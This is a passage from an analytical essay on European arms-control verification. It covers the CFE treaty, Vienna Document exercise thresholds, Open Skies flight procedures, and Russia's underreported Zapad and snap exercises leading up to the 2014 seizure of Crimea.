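- The naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep their weapons, but the Soviet Union counted them under its ceilings and promised, in a legally binding statement, to eliminate or convert the same number elsewhere. Inspectors could not visit these units routinely, though other states could request challenge inspections.
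- The missile forces kept their armoured vehicles, capped at 1,701, outside the treaty count.
- East of the Urals, the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 weapons by the end of 1995. This was only a political commitment and covered about a quarter of what it had moved. There would be no inspectors, so Moscow agreed to leave enough visible evidence for satellites.

Russia inherited the promise about the eastern weapons but destroyed few of them in 1992 and 1993 and not many more after that. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told the other parties that his country could not afford to finish and that neglect and bad weather had ruined the weapons anyway. In May 1996 the others accepted a new deadline of 2000, along with documentary evidence and visits by experts, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

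This is the clearest early case of displacement, but an unusual one, because the Soviet Union hid so little of it. It told the United States about the transfers, listed the naval units in its own data and then argued that the treaty did not apply to those units. Moving the weapons east was also legal, since no country had yet signed the treaty.

The Senate report in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* attributes the Soviet Union's movement of weapons to Asia partly to cuts it had decided on by itself and partly to its agreements to leave Eastern Europe. The remaining motive was to save weapons from destruction under the treaty. This motive came more from the ceilings than from the visibility rules, since the Soviet military would have had much less reason to move its tanks if it had only had to list them.

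Although the move avoided the treaty's terms, it gave Moscow little advantage. NATO governments worried that the weapons could quickly return, but tanks parked beyond the Urals could not take part in a surprise attack on Germany, and preventing such an attack was one of the treaty's main purposes. Many of the tanks ended up rusting.

### How much did the two agreements achieve?

In the 1990s, states destroyed about 50,000 weapons under the CFE treaty, inspectors made thousands of visits, and very large exercises became rare. But the Soviet threat disappeared in the same years, and most of this might have happened without the CFE treaty or the Vienna Document.

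The dates support that explanation. Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988, three months before the CFE negotiations opened, and Soviet holdings west of the Urals had fallen by more than half before the signing. The Warsaw Pact was collapsing while its members were still negotiating as a bloc. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* concludes that the treaty recorded a new military reality that would probably have emerged anyway.

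The decline in exercises is even weaker evidence. Anthony, in *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, explains that governments lowered the Vienna Document's thresholds over time because exercises were already becoming smaller and less frequent. A limit of one 40,000-strong exercise every three years does little to constrain an army that no longer wants to hold exercises that large.

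But the end of the Cold War is only part of the explanation. Yazov and the General Staff would hardly have fought for six months over a few thousand naval weapons if the ceilings had not mattered to them. Russian commanders also complained about the treaty's flank limits, which restricted the weapons they could keep in active units in the far north and the Caucasus. In 1993 Defence Minister Pavel Grachev demanded a revision, and the General Staff wanted room for another mechanised division. Russia was over the flank limits when they took full effect in November 1995, and the other parties agreed the next year to shrink the restricted area. The limits did obstruct Russian plans, but Russia responded by bargaining publicly and exceeding them openly.

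Inspection may also have made a difference. West of the Urals, where destruction was legally required and inspectors watched it, states eliminated tens of thousands of weapons. To the east, where the commitment was only political and was monitored only by satellite, Russia missed its deadline by years. Inspection may not explain the whole gap, since a government short of money would pay for its legal obligations first. Still, the comparison suggests that the treaty made Moscow's withdrawal irreversible, which it would not otherwise have been.

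The treaty worked worst where people were still fighting. Armenia and Azerbaijan, at war in the early 1990s, reported more weapons than their ceilings allowed but declared that they had nothing to destroy. Some equipment in the region belonged to armed groups that no government controlled, and no one claimed what retreating Russian troops had left behind. Without a political settlement, data exchanges and inspections appear to have done little to restrain states in the Caucasus.

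The two agreements probably helped make an existing peace more durable and easier to trust. It is much harder to tell whether they discouraged states from secretly seeking an advantage, because the major European powers had little reason to prepare for war against one another for most of the 1990s. The agreements would not face a real test until that changed.

### Why the Vienna Document was never properly updated

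The thresholds of 9,000 and 13,000 troops date from 1992. Since then European armies have shrunk and reorganised around smaller units, so a force below the thresholds is now a larger share of what a state can send to war. Governments on both sides recognised the problem, but at different times, and they were never willing to fix it at the same time.

Russia was the first to seek updates to the Vienna Document, and proposed several before 2014. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States and its allies showed little interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its participation in the CFE treaty in 2007. Russia did so in a dispute over NATO's enlargement and the alliance's refusal to ratify a revised version of the treaty, and it stopped sending Western governments CFE data.

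The disclosures Russia wanted would also have exposed mostly Western strengths. According to the Moscow-based PIR Center (2022), they included more information on naval forces, missile-defence bases and troops that NATO rotates through a country without stationing them there permanently.

The 2011 edition of the Vienna Document ended an 11-year deadlock, and the OSCE welcomed it as proof that states could still adapt their commitments. The changes were small, and Spain's delegation later called them cosmetic and procedural in a statement recorded in the OSCE's *928th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019). Russia acknowledged in a reply in the journal of the OSCE (2012) that, by June 2012, other delegations had spent five months raising problems with how it was applying the new text.

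After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the two sides switched positions, with NATO members now wanting a stronger document and Russia withdrawing its own proposals. The 2011 text provided for a new edition at least every five years, but in 2016 the participating states did not agree to issue one. According to the Security and Human Rights Monitor, Russia said it could imagine an update only if NATO abandoned its policy of "containment" and restored normal relations.

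In October 2019 Germany presented a joint proposal from 32 states, including the United States. They wanted lower thresholds for notice and observation, more inspections and evaluation visits, and larger teams, originally a Russian idea. They also wanted more information about snap exercises and a way to gather impartial facts when a state raised concerns about unusual military activities. The American delegation complained that some states were exploiting loopholes and holding large exercises near their neighbours' borders without notice. It also rejected voluntary reporting as a substitute, reasonably arguing that not every state would do it.

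Russia rejected the package within days. Russian diplomat Andrei Belousov told a United Nations committee that even a technical reissue made no sense while NATO was trying to restrain Russia. He cited the thousands of NATO troops rotating through areas near the Russian border (TASS's *Russia rejects proposals to modernize Vienna Document*). Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov repeated the argument that December. By 2021 the proposal had 34 sponsors, but adopting it required the agreement of all 57 OSCE participating states.

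Russia's complaint about rotating troops gave it a reason to want more reporting, and the package offered some, so the complaint alone does not easily explain Moscow's refusal. Russia may have been using the document as leverage in a wider dispute, as Western governments had done before 2014, or it may have valued the freedom to hold large exercises at short notice. Both could be true, and public statements do not show how much each mattered. Whatever the reason, the Vienna Document still had its Cold War exemption for snap exercises and its loophole for separate commands when the two sides again had reason to fear each other. In an interview on 6 December 2026 for Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026), Russia's chief delegate to the Vienna arms control talks questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in future arms control.

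## How Open Skies flights worked, 1989–2020

On 12 May 1989, in a speech at Texas A&M University, President George H. W. Bush proposed that NATO and Warsaw Pact members let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. Eisenhower had made his offer to the Soviet Union alone, at a time when it hid almost everything. Gorbachev was now promising *glasnost*, or openness, and Bush wanted to find out how far he would go. Bush said that Soviet willingness to accept the flights "would reveal their commitment to change". Woolf, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, quotes the passage in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (2019), testimony to Congress.

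Bush presented the flights as a complement to satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Revives Ike’s ‘Open Skies’ Proposal*. But the superpowers had been photographing each other from orbit for nearly thirty years, and it was unclear what aeroplanes would add. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keep the Eyes in the Skies* said the next month that it would be hard to think of a less relevant proposal.

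NATO adopted the idea anyway. By December 1989 it had settled on the main elements: access to each state's whole territory, yearly flight quotas based on a country's size, and a treaty among many states. Canada and Hungary flew a demonstration in January 1990, but conferences in Ottawa and Budapest that year ended without a treaty. When talks resumed in Vienna in September 1991, the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, so the negotiators wrote an agreement among individual countries rather than between two alliances. The Soviet Union, whose openness Bush had set out to test, dissolved that December. The United States, Canada and 22 European states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, according to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Open Skies Treaty* (1992).

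### Ten years of practice flights

The treaty could not enter into force until every state with a quota of eight or more flights had ratified it, so Russia could hold it up alone. Russian officers feared that the flights would be used for espionage. In *Cooperative transparency* (2019), Hartwig Spitzer, a Hamburg physicist who has followed the treaty since its beginnings, attributes the delay more to a deadlock between President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament. He notes that Russia ratified only in 2001, after Yeltsin had resigned. The treaty took effect on 1 January 2002.

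The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked what sensitive or commercially valuable information foreign crews might collect over the United States, but it approved its report on the treaty by 16 votes to one. According to Woolf, senators and witnesses worried less about Russia, because it had satellites, than about countries that had never been able to photograph the United States and about images leaking to governments or groups outside the treaty.

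During the ten-year wait, states flew about 400 trial flights over one another by mutual consent. Some of these produced useful information about weapons that Moscow had moved east of the Urals, where CFE inspectors had no right to go. Sokov thinks the trials also helped show Moscow that the treaty was useful, when it had fewer and fewer working surveillance satellites. By 2001 Russian officials saw the treaty as a cheap source of information. They therefore probably changed their minds at least as much because they needed photographs as because of any greater comfort with being observed.

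### One flight, from notice to photographs

Suppose Sweden, which joined after the treaty took effect, wanted to photograph army bases in north-western Russia. The treaty, available as the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), set a time limit for almost every step.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 72 hours before arrival | Sweden notifies Russia and all the other parties |
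| Within 24 hours of the notice | Russia acknowledges it |
| At least 24 hours before take-off | Sweden, whose team is now in Russia, hands over its planned route |
| Within 4 hours of receiving the route | Russia accepts it or proposes changes |
| Within 8 hours of receiving the route | The two sides agree, or Sweden may cancel without using up a flight |
| At least 4 hours before take-off | Inspection of the aircraft and sensors ends |
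| Within 96 hours of arrival | The observation flight ends |
| Within 7 days of leaving Russia | Sweden sends a report on the flight to all parties |

The first notice listed the crew, aircraft, starting airfield and approximate length of the flight, but not the route. For three days the Russians would know that a plane was coming but not which bases it would photograph.

If Sweden wanted to fly over Russia, Russia could insist on supplying the aircraft, which diplomats called the taxi option. This let a host keep out a foreign plane that it suspected of carrying hidden equipment. In that case, the Swedes had the right to inspect the Russian sensors. If the Swedes brought their own plane, Russian officials first checked the covers over its cameras, because the crew was not allowed to take photographs on the way in. The covers opened only from the outside, so nobody on board could open them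 in flight. The Russians could then inspect the aircraft and its sensors.

The Russians could propose a different route for only three reasons: unsafe weather, an unusable airfield, or a plan that broke the treaty's own rules, such as those on distance and altitude. Military secrecy was not a valid reason. If the route crossed a firing range, they had to explain the danger and then stop the firing or suggest another time, altitude or route. They could not use the danger to keep any place out of view.

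The negotiators also expected hosts to try diverting a plane once it was in the air. Air traffic control could change the route only because of events outside the host's control. According to an analysis of the treaty's articles published by the Federation of American Scientists, this wording was meant to stop hosts from inventing reasons to divert a plane.

Two Russian monitors, an interpreter and one more monitor for each sensor station flew with the Swedes. On short flights in small planes, the host could send only the two monitors and the interpreter, a rule added for Hungary, which planned to use aircraft with few seats. The monitors checked the plane's height, because a camera records finer detail from a lower height. The crew had to fly straight between agreed points and could not circle over a base without Russian consent, so they could photograph a unit but not stay to watch it.

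The crew could not transmit images from the air. After landing, both sides saw the film sealed in containers, and each could send officials to watch the other's laboratory develop it. When states began using digital cameras, inspectors from both sides supervised the copying of the images and the erasure of the raw data.

### What the limits protected

The Helsinki rules had covered only a strip of Soviet territory, and the CFE treaty and Vienna Document left out Siberia. Open Skies covered its members' entire territory. As Davis explains in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, states could not declare any area or military installation off limits. This ended the simplest form of displacement, since Russia could no longer put tanks beyond observers' reach by sending them across the Urals, although it could still hide them indoors.

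States opened their whole territory in exchange for limits on how much detail a visitor could see. Each limit is a ground resolution, the smallest distance between two objects at which an image still shows them as separate.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Film and video cameras | 30 cm | Record visible detail in daylight |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | Detect differences in heat by day or night |
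| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | Make images in darkness and through cloud |

In a photograph with 30 cm resolution, a tank about seven metres long and three and a half metres wide covers roughly 23 by 12 units of 30 cm each. An analyst could recognise the tank and count any others beside it. Aircraft, missile sites and submarines in port were also visible. According to Spitzer, the 30 cm limit excluded details such as a tank's antenna. The limit therefore reduced collateral disclosure, because a neighbour could get a good idea of a force's size and location without learning much about how its equipment worked. In a radar image with three-metre resolution, a tank that size would be little more than a dot.

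Radar and infrared sensors could have helped with darkness and cloud, two of the easiest ways to avoid a camera. But *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef, 2020) reports that no treaty flights were using either sensor in 2020. Crews relied on cameras and sometimes flew low to get under the cloud. Swedish equipment could work as low as about 1,800 metres and some Russian equipment as low as about 1,100, but even that was too high when the cloud was very low.

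Every sensor had to be commercially available to all parties, so a technically advanced state could not bring a camera that other parties were unable to buy. The treaty also banned equipment for intercepting radio signals, so a plane could photograph a headquarters but could not legally record its transmissions.

Each state had a passive quota, the most flights it had to accept each year, and an active quota, the most it could make over other states. The active quota could not exceed the passive one. The United States had a quota of 42, and Russia and Belarus shared another 42. Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine had 12 each, and Portugal had two. No state could take more than half of another's passive quota, so the United States could not use all the flights over Russia and leave none for Norway or Poland.

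The first allocation showed where governments wanted to look. Eleven parties, counting Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as one, received a total of 28 flights over Russia and Belarus. Russia and Belarus received four flights over the United States, and no other party received any there.

Each flight also had a maximum distance. In 1992 the longest permitted flight over Russia was 6,500 kilometres. American film cameras could cover a strip up to about 23 kilometres wide, so a flight of that length could photograph around 150,000 square kilometres, less than 1% of the country. Even 42 such flights in a year, all in perfect weather and never covering the same ground twice, would have photographed little more than a third of Russia. Open Skies could therefore be used to check chosen places, but not to keep a large country under constant watch.

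### The same photographs for both sides

If Sweden photographed a Russian base, Russia was entitled to a copy of the images. When the plane carried two sets of film, the side that had not supplied the aircraft chose which set to keep, so the other side gained nothing by making one set better. Any other party to the treaty could buy copies too. Sweden had to circulate a report listing when and where each sensor had been working, so the other parties knew what they could order.

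Every party could therefore find out which places Sweden had wanted to see, much as members of a shared AI advisor would see one another's questions under the visible-query rule. Other countries could not see what Swedish analysts concluded from the photographs. The parties treated the images as confidential and did not share them even with NATO or the OSCE as organisations.

Shared copies made the photographs harder to dispute. Both governments had watched people handle the film or data and knew when and where the crew had taken each image. Neither could plausibly dismiss the other's photographs as forgeries, and a small country could use them in an argument with a large one. Spitzer reports that companies selling satellite images acknowledge they can't offer the same assurance, because they process their data without outside checks.

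Under the rule, a host could also examine its own copy to see exactly how its bases looked to foreign analysts. This could help an honest government understand why a neighbour was worried. The drawback was that a government making secret preparations could check whether its camouflage had worked and improve it before the next visit.

### Why small states gained most

The United States did not expect to learn much from the flights beyond what its satellites could show. According to Woolf, the experts and officials who testified to the Senate in 1992 broadly agreed on this and said much the same about Russia. John Hawes, the chief American delegate to the talks, argued that the United States would benefit indirectly, because most of its partners would be able to observe the whole territory of other states for the first time and would feel safer as a result.

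The United States was unlikely to share its most secret satellite images with governments that had no satellites. Open Skies let those governments choose the target, put their own officers on the plane and study the photographs at home. The OSCE's page on the body that runs the treaty, *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, describes the treaty's purpose as giving all participants such information "regardless of size".

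Commercial satellites later weakened this argument. By the late 2010s, companies were selling images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly better than the treaty allowed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Treaty on Open Skies* (2017). But clouds still blocked satellite cameras, and an aircraft could sometimes fly beneath them.

Aircraft could also be cheaper than satellites. Germany, which had lost its own Open Skies plane in a collision in 1997, was renting a Swedish one for about €50,000 a flight, not counting its team's salaries. Spitzer calculates that one flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites for less than the same number of high-resolution satellite images would cost. By then satellites could match the sharpness of the aircraft's images, so the flights' main advantages were price, flexibility and the trustworthiness of their images.

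Small states still partly depended on other countries' aircraft. Only nine parties had certified aircraft in 2020, and one, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. Parties without aircraft rented planes or shared flights. Graef counts 57 flights that European states and Canada made on American aircraft between 2002 and 2019. The Swedish and Romanian planes had a range of less than 3,000 kilometres, so most flights from Ulan-Ude over Siberia used the American aircraft. A small country could observe the nearest Russian forces without much help, but it usually needed an American or Russian plane to observe territory deep in Asia.

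### The flying record

The parties had made 1,500 flights by early October 2019 (Woolf, *The Open Skies Treaty*, 2019). They started slowly, with 430 flights between 2002 and 2007 (Spitzer, *News from Open Skies*). After that they averaged about 100 a year, excluding 2018, when a dispute between Georgia and Russia stopped the regular flights.

Almost a third of all flights went over Russia and Belarus. NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another, so they concentrated mostly on Russia. In 2017 Russia made 42 flights over NATO countries, seven of them over the United States. Ukraine made 12 flights that year, Sweden six and Finland two. The United States completed only 64% of the flights it had scheduled over Russia in 2017. Its aircraft were nearly 60 years old and kept breaking down.

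States used the photographs to prepare for CFE inspections, to check sites where chemical weapons were stored or destroyed, and to monitor nuclear and missile bases. The flights therefore had practical value, although the American arms control expert Michael Krepon thought the treaty's real point had always been its symbolism. His view fits the United States, which already had better pictures, more than it fits Poland or Finland.

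The number of completed flights is good evidence that rival armed forces could run an intrusive system together for almost two decades. Russian officers let foreign crews photograph their bases for most of that time, although disputes over particular restrictions grew after 2010. The number of flights is much weaker evidence that they discouraged secret preparations. Spitzer describes no case in which a government gave up a hidden project because a plane might photograph it.

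### What a host could hide

The warning time gave a host several chances to hide things. The Congressional Research Service (2019) observed that 72 hours' notice allowed the host to suspend sensitive exercises or activities. Once the visitors submitted their route, the host had about another day to cover equipment along it. If both sides used the minimum times, the host had at least four days between the first notice and take-off.

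Four days is plenty of time to hide something small or mobile. Soldiers can drive a new missile launcher into a garage, put a tarpaulin over an unfamiliar radar or postpone a test. Because they knew the route, they would only have to do this at the bases the plane would pass. In Korea in 1950, the Chinese army hid a whole invasion force from aircraft that came without notice. Modern divisions are harder to hide because they depend on tanks, trucks and fuel depots, but a host under Open Skies also knew when the plane would come.

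No government could remove something large and fixed, such as a runway, a missile silo or a half-built warship, in four days. Nor could it easily conceal an invasion force of tens of thousands of soldiers, because dispersing the vehicles would leave tracks and empty camps and disrupt the preparations. Its planners faced a version of Darilek's double bind, since hiding the force would delay the invasion and leaving it in place would let foreign governments photograph it.

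The planner's best chance was to finish between flights. A typical base might go months without being overflown, and no state had to accept more than one observation flight at a time. Neighbours could save some of their quota for a crisis, but they could not exceed it over a suspected aggressor without its consent. A threatened country could invite a flight over its own side of the border, as Ukraine did in 2014.

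Open Skies cameras could not photograph anything under a roof. The flights would probably have missed Iraq's hidden uranium enrichment equipment. Unlike the IAEA's inspectors before 1991, crews could look at undeclared buildings, but a photograph of a warehouse roof would not have shown the magnets inside. The flights were even less suited to revealing computer code, laboratory research or a decision to attack.

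For these reasons, the flights were most likely to discourage a state from secretly building up large forces outdoors. But these preparations were also the ones American satellites were most likely to find, so the flights probably added only a little deterrence against Russia, mainly through the chance that several governments would hold the same undisputed photographs instead of having to trust an American description of secret ones.

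A host that used the advance notice to hide a unit risked drawing attention to it, because satellites could photograph the base before, during and after a visit and show that the unit disappeared whenever foreign planes were due. Only governments with good satellite coverage could make this check. States without it relied most on Open Skies and were also the easiest to deceive.

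## Underreported exercises and the seizure of Crimea, 2008–2021

A host could hide a unit from an Open Skies camera only by moving it or covering it. Avoiding the Vienna Document's observers could be easier, because the duty to invite them depended on a troop count that the host supplied. In the summer of 2008 Russia announced that 8,000 troops were taking part in Kavkaz 2008, an exercise near its border with Georgia. General Yuri Netkachev told a Russian newspaper that the figure was "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting foreign observers. The troops stayed when the exercise ended on 2 August, and five days later about 40,000 Russian soldiers began operations in Georgia, according to NATO (2017).

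Schmidt reports in *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management* that an Open Skies flight in April 2008 and a CFE inspection in Georgia that June both pointed to unusual military preparations, but that other governments did not take these signs seriously.

### Counting the Zapad exercises

In 2009, 2013 and 2017 Russia and Belarus held large joint exercises called Zapad ("West"). The declared totals all fell just short of 13,000 troops, the size at which a state must invite observers. Outside estimates were higher, but they varied widely depending on what each estimator counted as part of the exercise.

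| | Declared troops | Estimates for the exercise itself | Estimates including linked activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2009 | 12,500 | 13,000–18,000 | 33,000 |
| Zapad 2013 | 12,500 | 13,000–20,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | About 30,000 | 45,000–70,000 |

For 2009, the official total included 6,000 Russians, according to *Zapad 2009 Rehearses Countering a NATO Attack on Belarus* (Eurasia Daily Monitor, 2009). A NATO spokesman put the total at about 13,000 troops and said the alliance considered the missing invitation a violation, the Belarusian news site Charter 97 (2009) reported. NATO's military staff counted 11,000 Russians and 7,000 Belarusians, plus 15,000 Russians in an overlapping exercise called Ladoga, according to a leaked American cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop. The staff also assessed that Zapad and Ladoga had shared a command centre. If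 they did, the two were one exercise of 33,000 under the single-command wording, and Russia broke the rule. If the commands were separate, the remaining dispute is whether 6,000 or 11,000 Russians took part in Zapad.

The 2013 figures are less certain. In *Russia's Zapad 2013 Military Exercise* (Zdanavičius and Czekaj, eds., 2015), two Swedish analysts using open sources ask whether about 13,000, 20,000 or 70,000 people took part, and say the answer depends on which simultaneous activities belonged to Zapad. Another contributor, Stephen Blank, prefers 70,000, a figure he got from Westerners speaking off the record. NATO later published an estimate of 90,000 without explaining it. The larger estimates include activities such as a separate Northern Fleet exercise, and Blank also describes a snap inspection of interior ministry troops. The Vienna Document does not cover internal security forces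 and covers naval forces only in part, so even an honest notice would have left out some of these people.

Before the 2017 exercise began, Igor Sutyagin estimated how many troops would take part in *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. He added up the strength of the units that Russian and Belarusian officials had said or implied would be involved. His list comes to about 20,000 airborne troops, 11,700 from the Baltic Fleet's land forces and 9,800 from the Northern Fleet's. Adding the declared 12,700 makes about 54,000, but he gives a total of 65,000 to 70,000 and does not explain the difference. His method also assumes that whole units took part.

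Later estimates were lower. A Carnegie Endowment paper cites the American analyst Michael Kofman's total of 45,000 and another assessment of 48,000 Russians, about 23,000 of them in the areas officially set aside for the exercise. Adding roughly 7,000 Belarusians to those 23,000 gives the 30,000 in the table. Belarus reported 10,175 troops on its territory, close to NATO's estimate of 12,000, so nearly all the disagreement is about the number of troops in Russia, where Moscow had declared 2,500.

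NATO argued that Russia's activities that September, from the Arctic to the Pacific, amounted to a single strategic exercise. The General Staff may well have planned them that way. General Oleg Salyukov, who commanded Russia's ground forces, said afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise". But a submarine in the Barents Sea or a regiment in Siberia would not have counted under the Vienna Document, even if both were part of the same plan.

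Taken together, the declared totals are suspicious. Between 2008 and 2017 Russia held six of its big annual exercises in its western and southern military districts, and announced between 8,000 and 12,700 troops for each. Four of the six totals were between 11,900 and 12,700. For its 2014 and 2015 exercises in the eastern and central districts, which are mostly outside the area the Vienna Document covers, it announced 100,000 and 95,000. Lehti (2023), in *Use and abuse of international law*, calls this a double standard. For Kavkaz 2016, in the south, Russia's news agency reported more than 120,000 participants, including civilians, but no more than 12,500 at any one time.

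In *Beyond Zapad 2017*, Litzenberger (2017), a former American diplomat at NATO, writes that NATO officials told him Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. His evidence includes the 2014 and 2015 exercises, which weakens it, because Russia had little duty to report troops in the Far East. Some of the gap between the troop numbers Russia declared and those it claimed publicly may also come from boasting. In *Rehearsals for war*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, the Russian military analyst Aleksandr Golts examines a 2013 exercise in the Far East. The defence ministry claimed that it involved 160,000 soldiers and eventually 5,000 tanks and armoured vehicles, but the district had little more than 1,000 such vehicles. Golts suspects that most of the soldiers never went anywhere.

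Even with that allowance, displacement should produce totals bunched just below a threshold. Russia kept training on a large scale in the west and reported it as separate, smaller exercises. The rule may still have had some effect, since troops who train separately get less practice at fighting as one force. RUSI's *Understanding Russia's Great Games* says that Russia did not practise operations on the scale of Zapad-81 in its western district again until 2021. But nothing in the record links that gap to fear of observers, and the army was short of money and men for much of the period.

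Russia's neighbours knew months ahead that each Zapad was coming, but they had no believable figure for its size, and some guessed. Before Zapad 2017, senior NATO officials spoke of 100,000 troops, with no visible evidence according to the Carnegie paper, and Moscow then mocked them for exaggerating. By 2021 Moscow was more open about the size. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021* puts the 2021 exercise at 200,000 troops and cites Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, for a figure of 20,000 at one training ground on one day.

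### Exercises without notice

From 2013 Russia also often held snap exercises. Anthony reports that it held six in 2013 and that the one in February was the largest of its kind in two decades. By November 2017 Gerasimov had counted 24 that were at least as large as most of the annual exercises. Some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops.

The army had good reasons to practise this way. In 1999, it had needed about three weeks to start deploying after Chechen fighters entered neighbouring Dagestan. Reforms after 2008 replaced half-empty units with fully manned ones, and commanders wanted to know if these could move at short notice. Sometimes they could not. During the Far Eastern exercise of 2013, aircraft bound for the island of Sakhalin lost ten hours at Khabarovsk because they could not refuel there. A rehearsed exercise would probably not have revealed that problem.

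Russian officials defended the snap exercises by pointing to the Vienna Document's exemption for exercises whose troops get no advance notice. Western critics accepted that the exemption existed, but Litzenberger complains that it was never meant to be used routinely to avoid observers and frighten neighbours. Outsiders also had no good way to check whether commanders had really been surprised.

In March 2015 Russia began a snap exercise in the Arctic and its western district while Norway was holding an exercise near the Russian border that it had announced well in advance. The Russian exercise grew much larger than Moscow had first said. NATO StratCom COE's *Russian Snap Exercises in the High North* (2019) finds considerable debate over whether the exercise broke the Vienna Document and concludes that the habitual use of such exercises undermined the agreement. Norway, the state with the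 most reason to object, did not complain to the OSCE.

Golts believes that the defence ministry chose snap exercises partly to avoid notification and observation. That would be displacement into an exempt form of exercise, but there is room for doubt because the exemption had existed since 1986 and Russia began to exploit it on this scale only when its army could move within hours. Whatever the motive, Russia's neighbours lost the 42 days' warning that an ordinary exercise of the same size would have given them.

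### The Russian reply

In *The Future of the Vienna Document*, Shakirov (2019) presents Moscow's case, arguing that Russia met its formal commitments but that the document did not cover much of what worried Russia about NATO. By February 2018 the alliance had about 4,700 soldiers in the Baltic states and Poland, but the reporting rules for permanent forces did not apply to them because their units rotated. Warships were also largely exempt. By the Russian defence ministry's count, NATO exercises nearly doubled between 2014 and 2017, to 548 a year, with about 30 a year near Russia's western borders. Russia had also proposed the 2012 decision that encouraged states to announce major exercises below the thresholds.

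Some of this is well supported. Schmidt, a German researcher who is not an advocate for Moscow, describes placing large units under different commands to stay below the thresholds as "a common practice of many countries". NATO states had also shown that inspections don't necessarily stop a government from using force. Before the Kosovo war of 1999, they let Russian and Belarusian inspectors check their military preparations, then bombed Yugoslavia.

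The comparison fails because the two sides treated observers differently. The states taking part in Saber Guardian, a US-led exercise of about 25,000 troops in 2017, held the required observation. For its own exercises, Russia offered foreign military attachés one-day briefings, whereas full observation lasts as long as the exercise is above the threshold and includes flights over the area. Russia held its 2016 briefing in Crimea, and NATO attachés stayed away because attending would have appeared to accept the annexation. Shakirov himself suggests that Moscow could reassure its neighbours by holding one fully observed exercise, which it could have done without amending the Vienna Document.

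### The snap exercise of February 2014

On 22 February 2014 Ukraine's parliament removed President Viktor Yanukovych, who had fled Kyiv after months of protests. Four days later President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise in Russia's western and central districts. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu said it involved 150,000 troops, but Russia's notice under the Vienna Document listed 38,000.

Shoigu's deputy, Anatoly Antonov, warned against confusing the two numbers. He said that only 38,000 ground troops, airborne troops and marines fell under the Vienna Document, and only for 72 hours. Golts takes this to mean that most of the others were supposed to be beyond the Urals. The smaller figure was still almost three times the observation threshold, but the document doesn't require observers at a snap exercise of 72 hours or less. The figure was also just under 40,000, and the document allows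 a state only one exercise above that size in three years.

On 3 March, when the three days ended, Moscow declared the exercise over. Units stayed near Ukraine, now officially on separate exercises, each too small to require observers. Within a week Russia had relied on the Vienna Document's geographical limit, its 72-hour exemption and its single-command wording.

Meanwhile soldiers without insignia were taking over Crimea, where Russia had long based its Black Sea Fleet. Much of this happened in plain view. *Information about situation in Crimea* (2014), a Ukrainian account of 4 March reposted by the Australian diaspora federation AFUO, records that a large Russian landing ship moored in Sevastopol at 8.50 pm on 27 February. Ukraine's foreign ministry had asked Russia to coordinate its movements, as a 1997 agreement required, and proposed consultations. Putin denied that Russian troops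 had deployed and called the armed men "local militia", according to RIA Novosti (2014). In April he acknowledged that Russian servicemen had been there.

Anthony writes that the exercise appears to have put forces in position for Crimea and provided cover while special forces and airborne troops moved in. Golts adds that the troops massing on Ukraine's eastern border were initially a decoy, meant to draw Ukrainian forces there and keep them out of Crimea. Because a decoy works only if the other side sees it, Russia had no reason to hide this large force, which the Vienna Document was best at detecting. It did have strong reason to conceal the identity and purpose of the much smaller force in Crimea.

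In April 2013, a snap exercise sent airborne troops and special forces to the Black Sea coast while landing ships put to sea with marines on board. Golts says the 2014 operation repeated this scenario precisely. The press had reported some of those movements, so the difficulty was guessing their purpose.

### Questions, inspectors and aircraft

From late February Ukraine repeatedly used the unusual military activities procedure to demand explanations. Russia answered that the procedure did not cover its activities. The German diplomat Lüdeking (2015) adds in *Military Confidence-Building and Conventional Arms Control in Europe* that when fighting later spread to eastern Ukraine, Russia rejected further requests on the grounds that Ukraine had not reported its own operations there.

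The United States submitted its own questions on 28 March, asking which Russian units were near the border, how strong they were and how long they would stay. On 4 April Russia refused to attend consultations and called the request "anti-Russia". The general meeting took place three days later without the answers. Baer (2014), the American ambassador, insisted in his speech to that meeting, *Military Activities of Russia on the Border with Ukraine*, that the forces exceeded the reporting thresholds and that the procedure applied even if they did not. His second point was well founded, but the procedure gave him no way to compel a reply.

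Ukraine also invited foreign officers to visit, under a provision that no state had used before. By 7 March the group had 52 people from 28 states, according to the OSCE's *Attempt to visit Crimea aborted at Armyansk crossing* (2014). At Armyansk, on the edge of Crimea, the visitors found one checkpoint run by Ukrainian forces and another by unidentified soldiers, who would not let them through. They tried several times and never got in. Visits under the Vienna Document depend on the host government controlling the territory to be inspected, and Ukraine no longer controlled Crimea.

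Switzerland, a Baltic state (Lithuania in Lüdeking's account, Latvia in another) and Ukraine each carried out an inspection in Russia around the time of the exercises. Lüdeking says they found no evidence of a breach. These filled Russia's quota of three inspections for 2014 before the end of March, and Moscow refused to accept more. Brookings' *The Vienna Document, the Open Skies Treaty and the Ukraine Crisis* (2014) explains that two of the inspections covered exercises in the north-west, so only Ukraine's own team looked at the border regions of Belgorod and Kursk.

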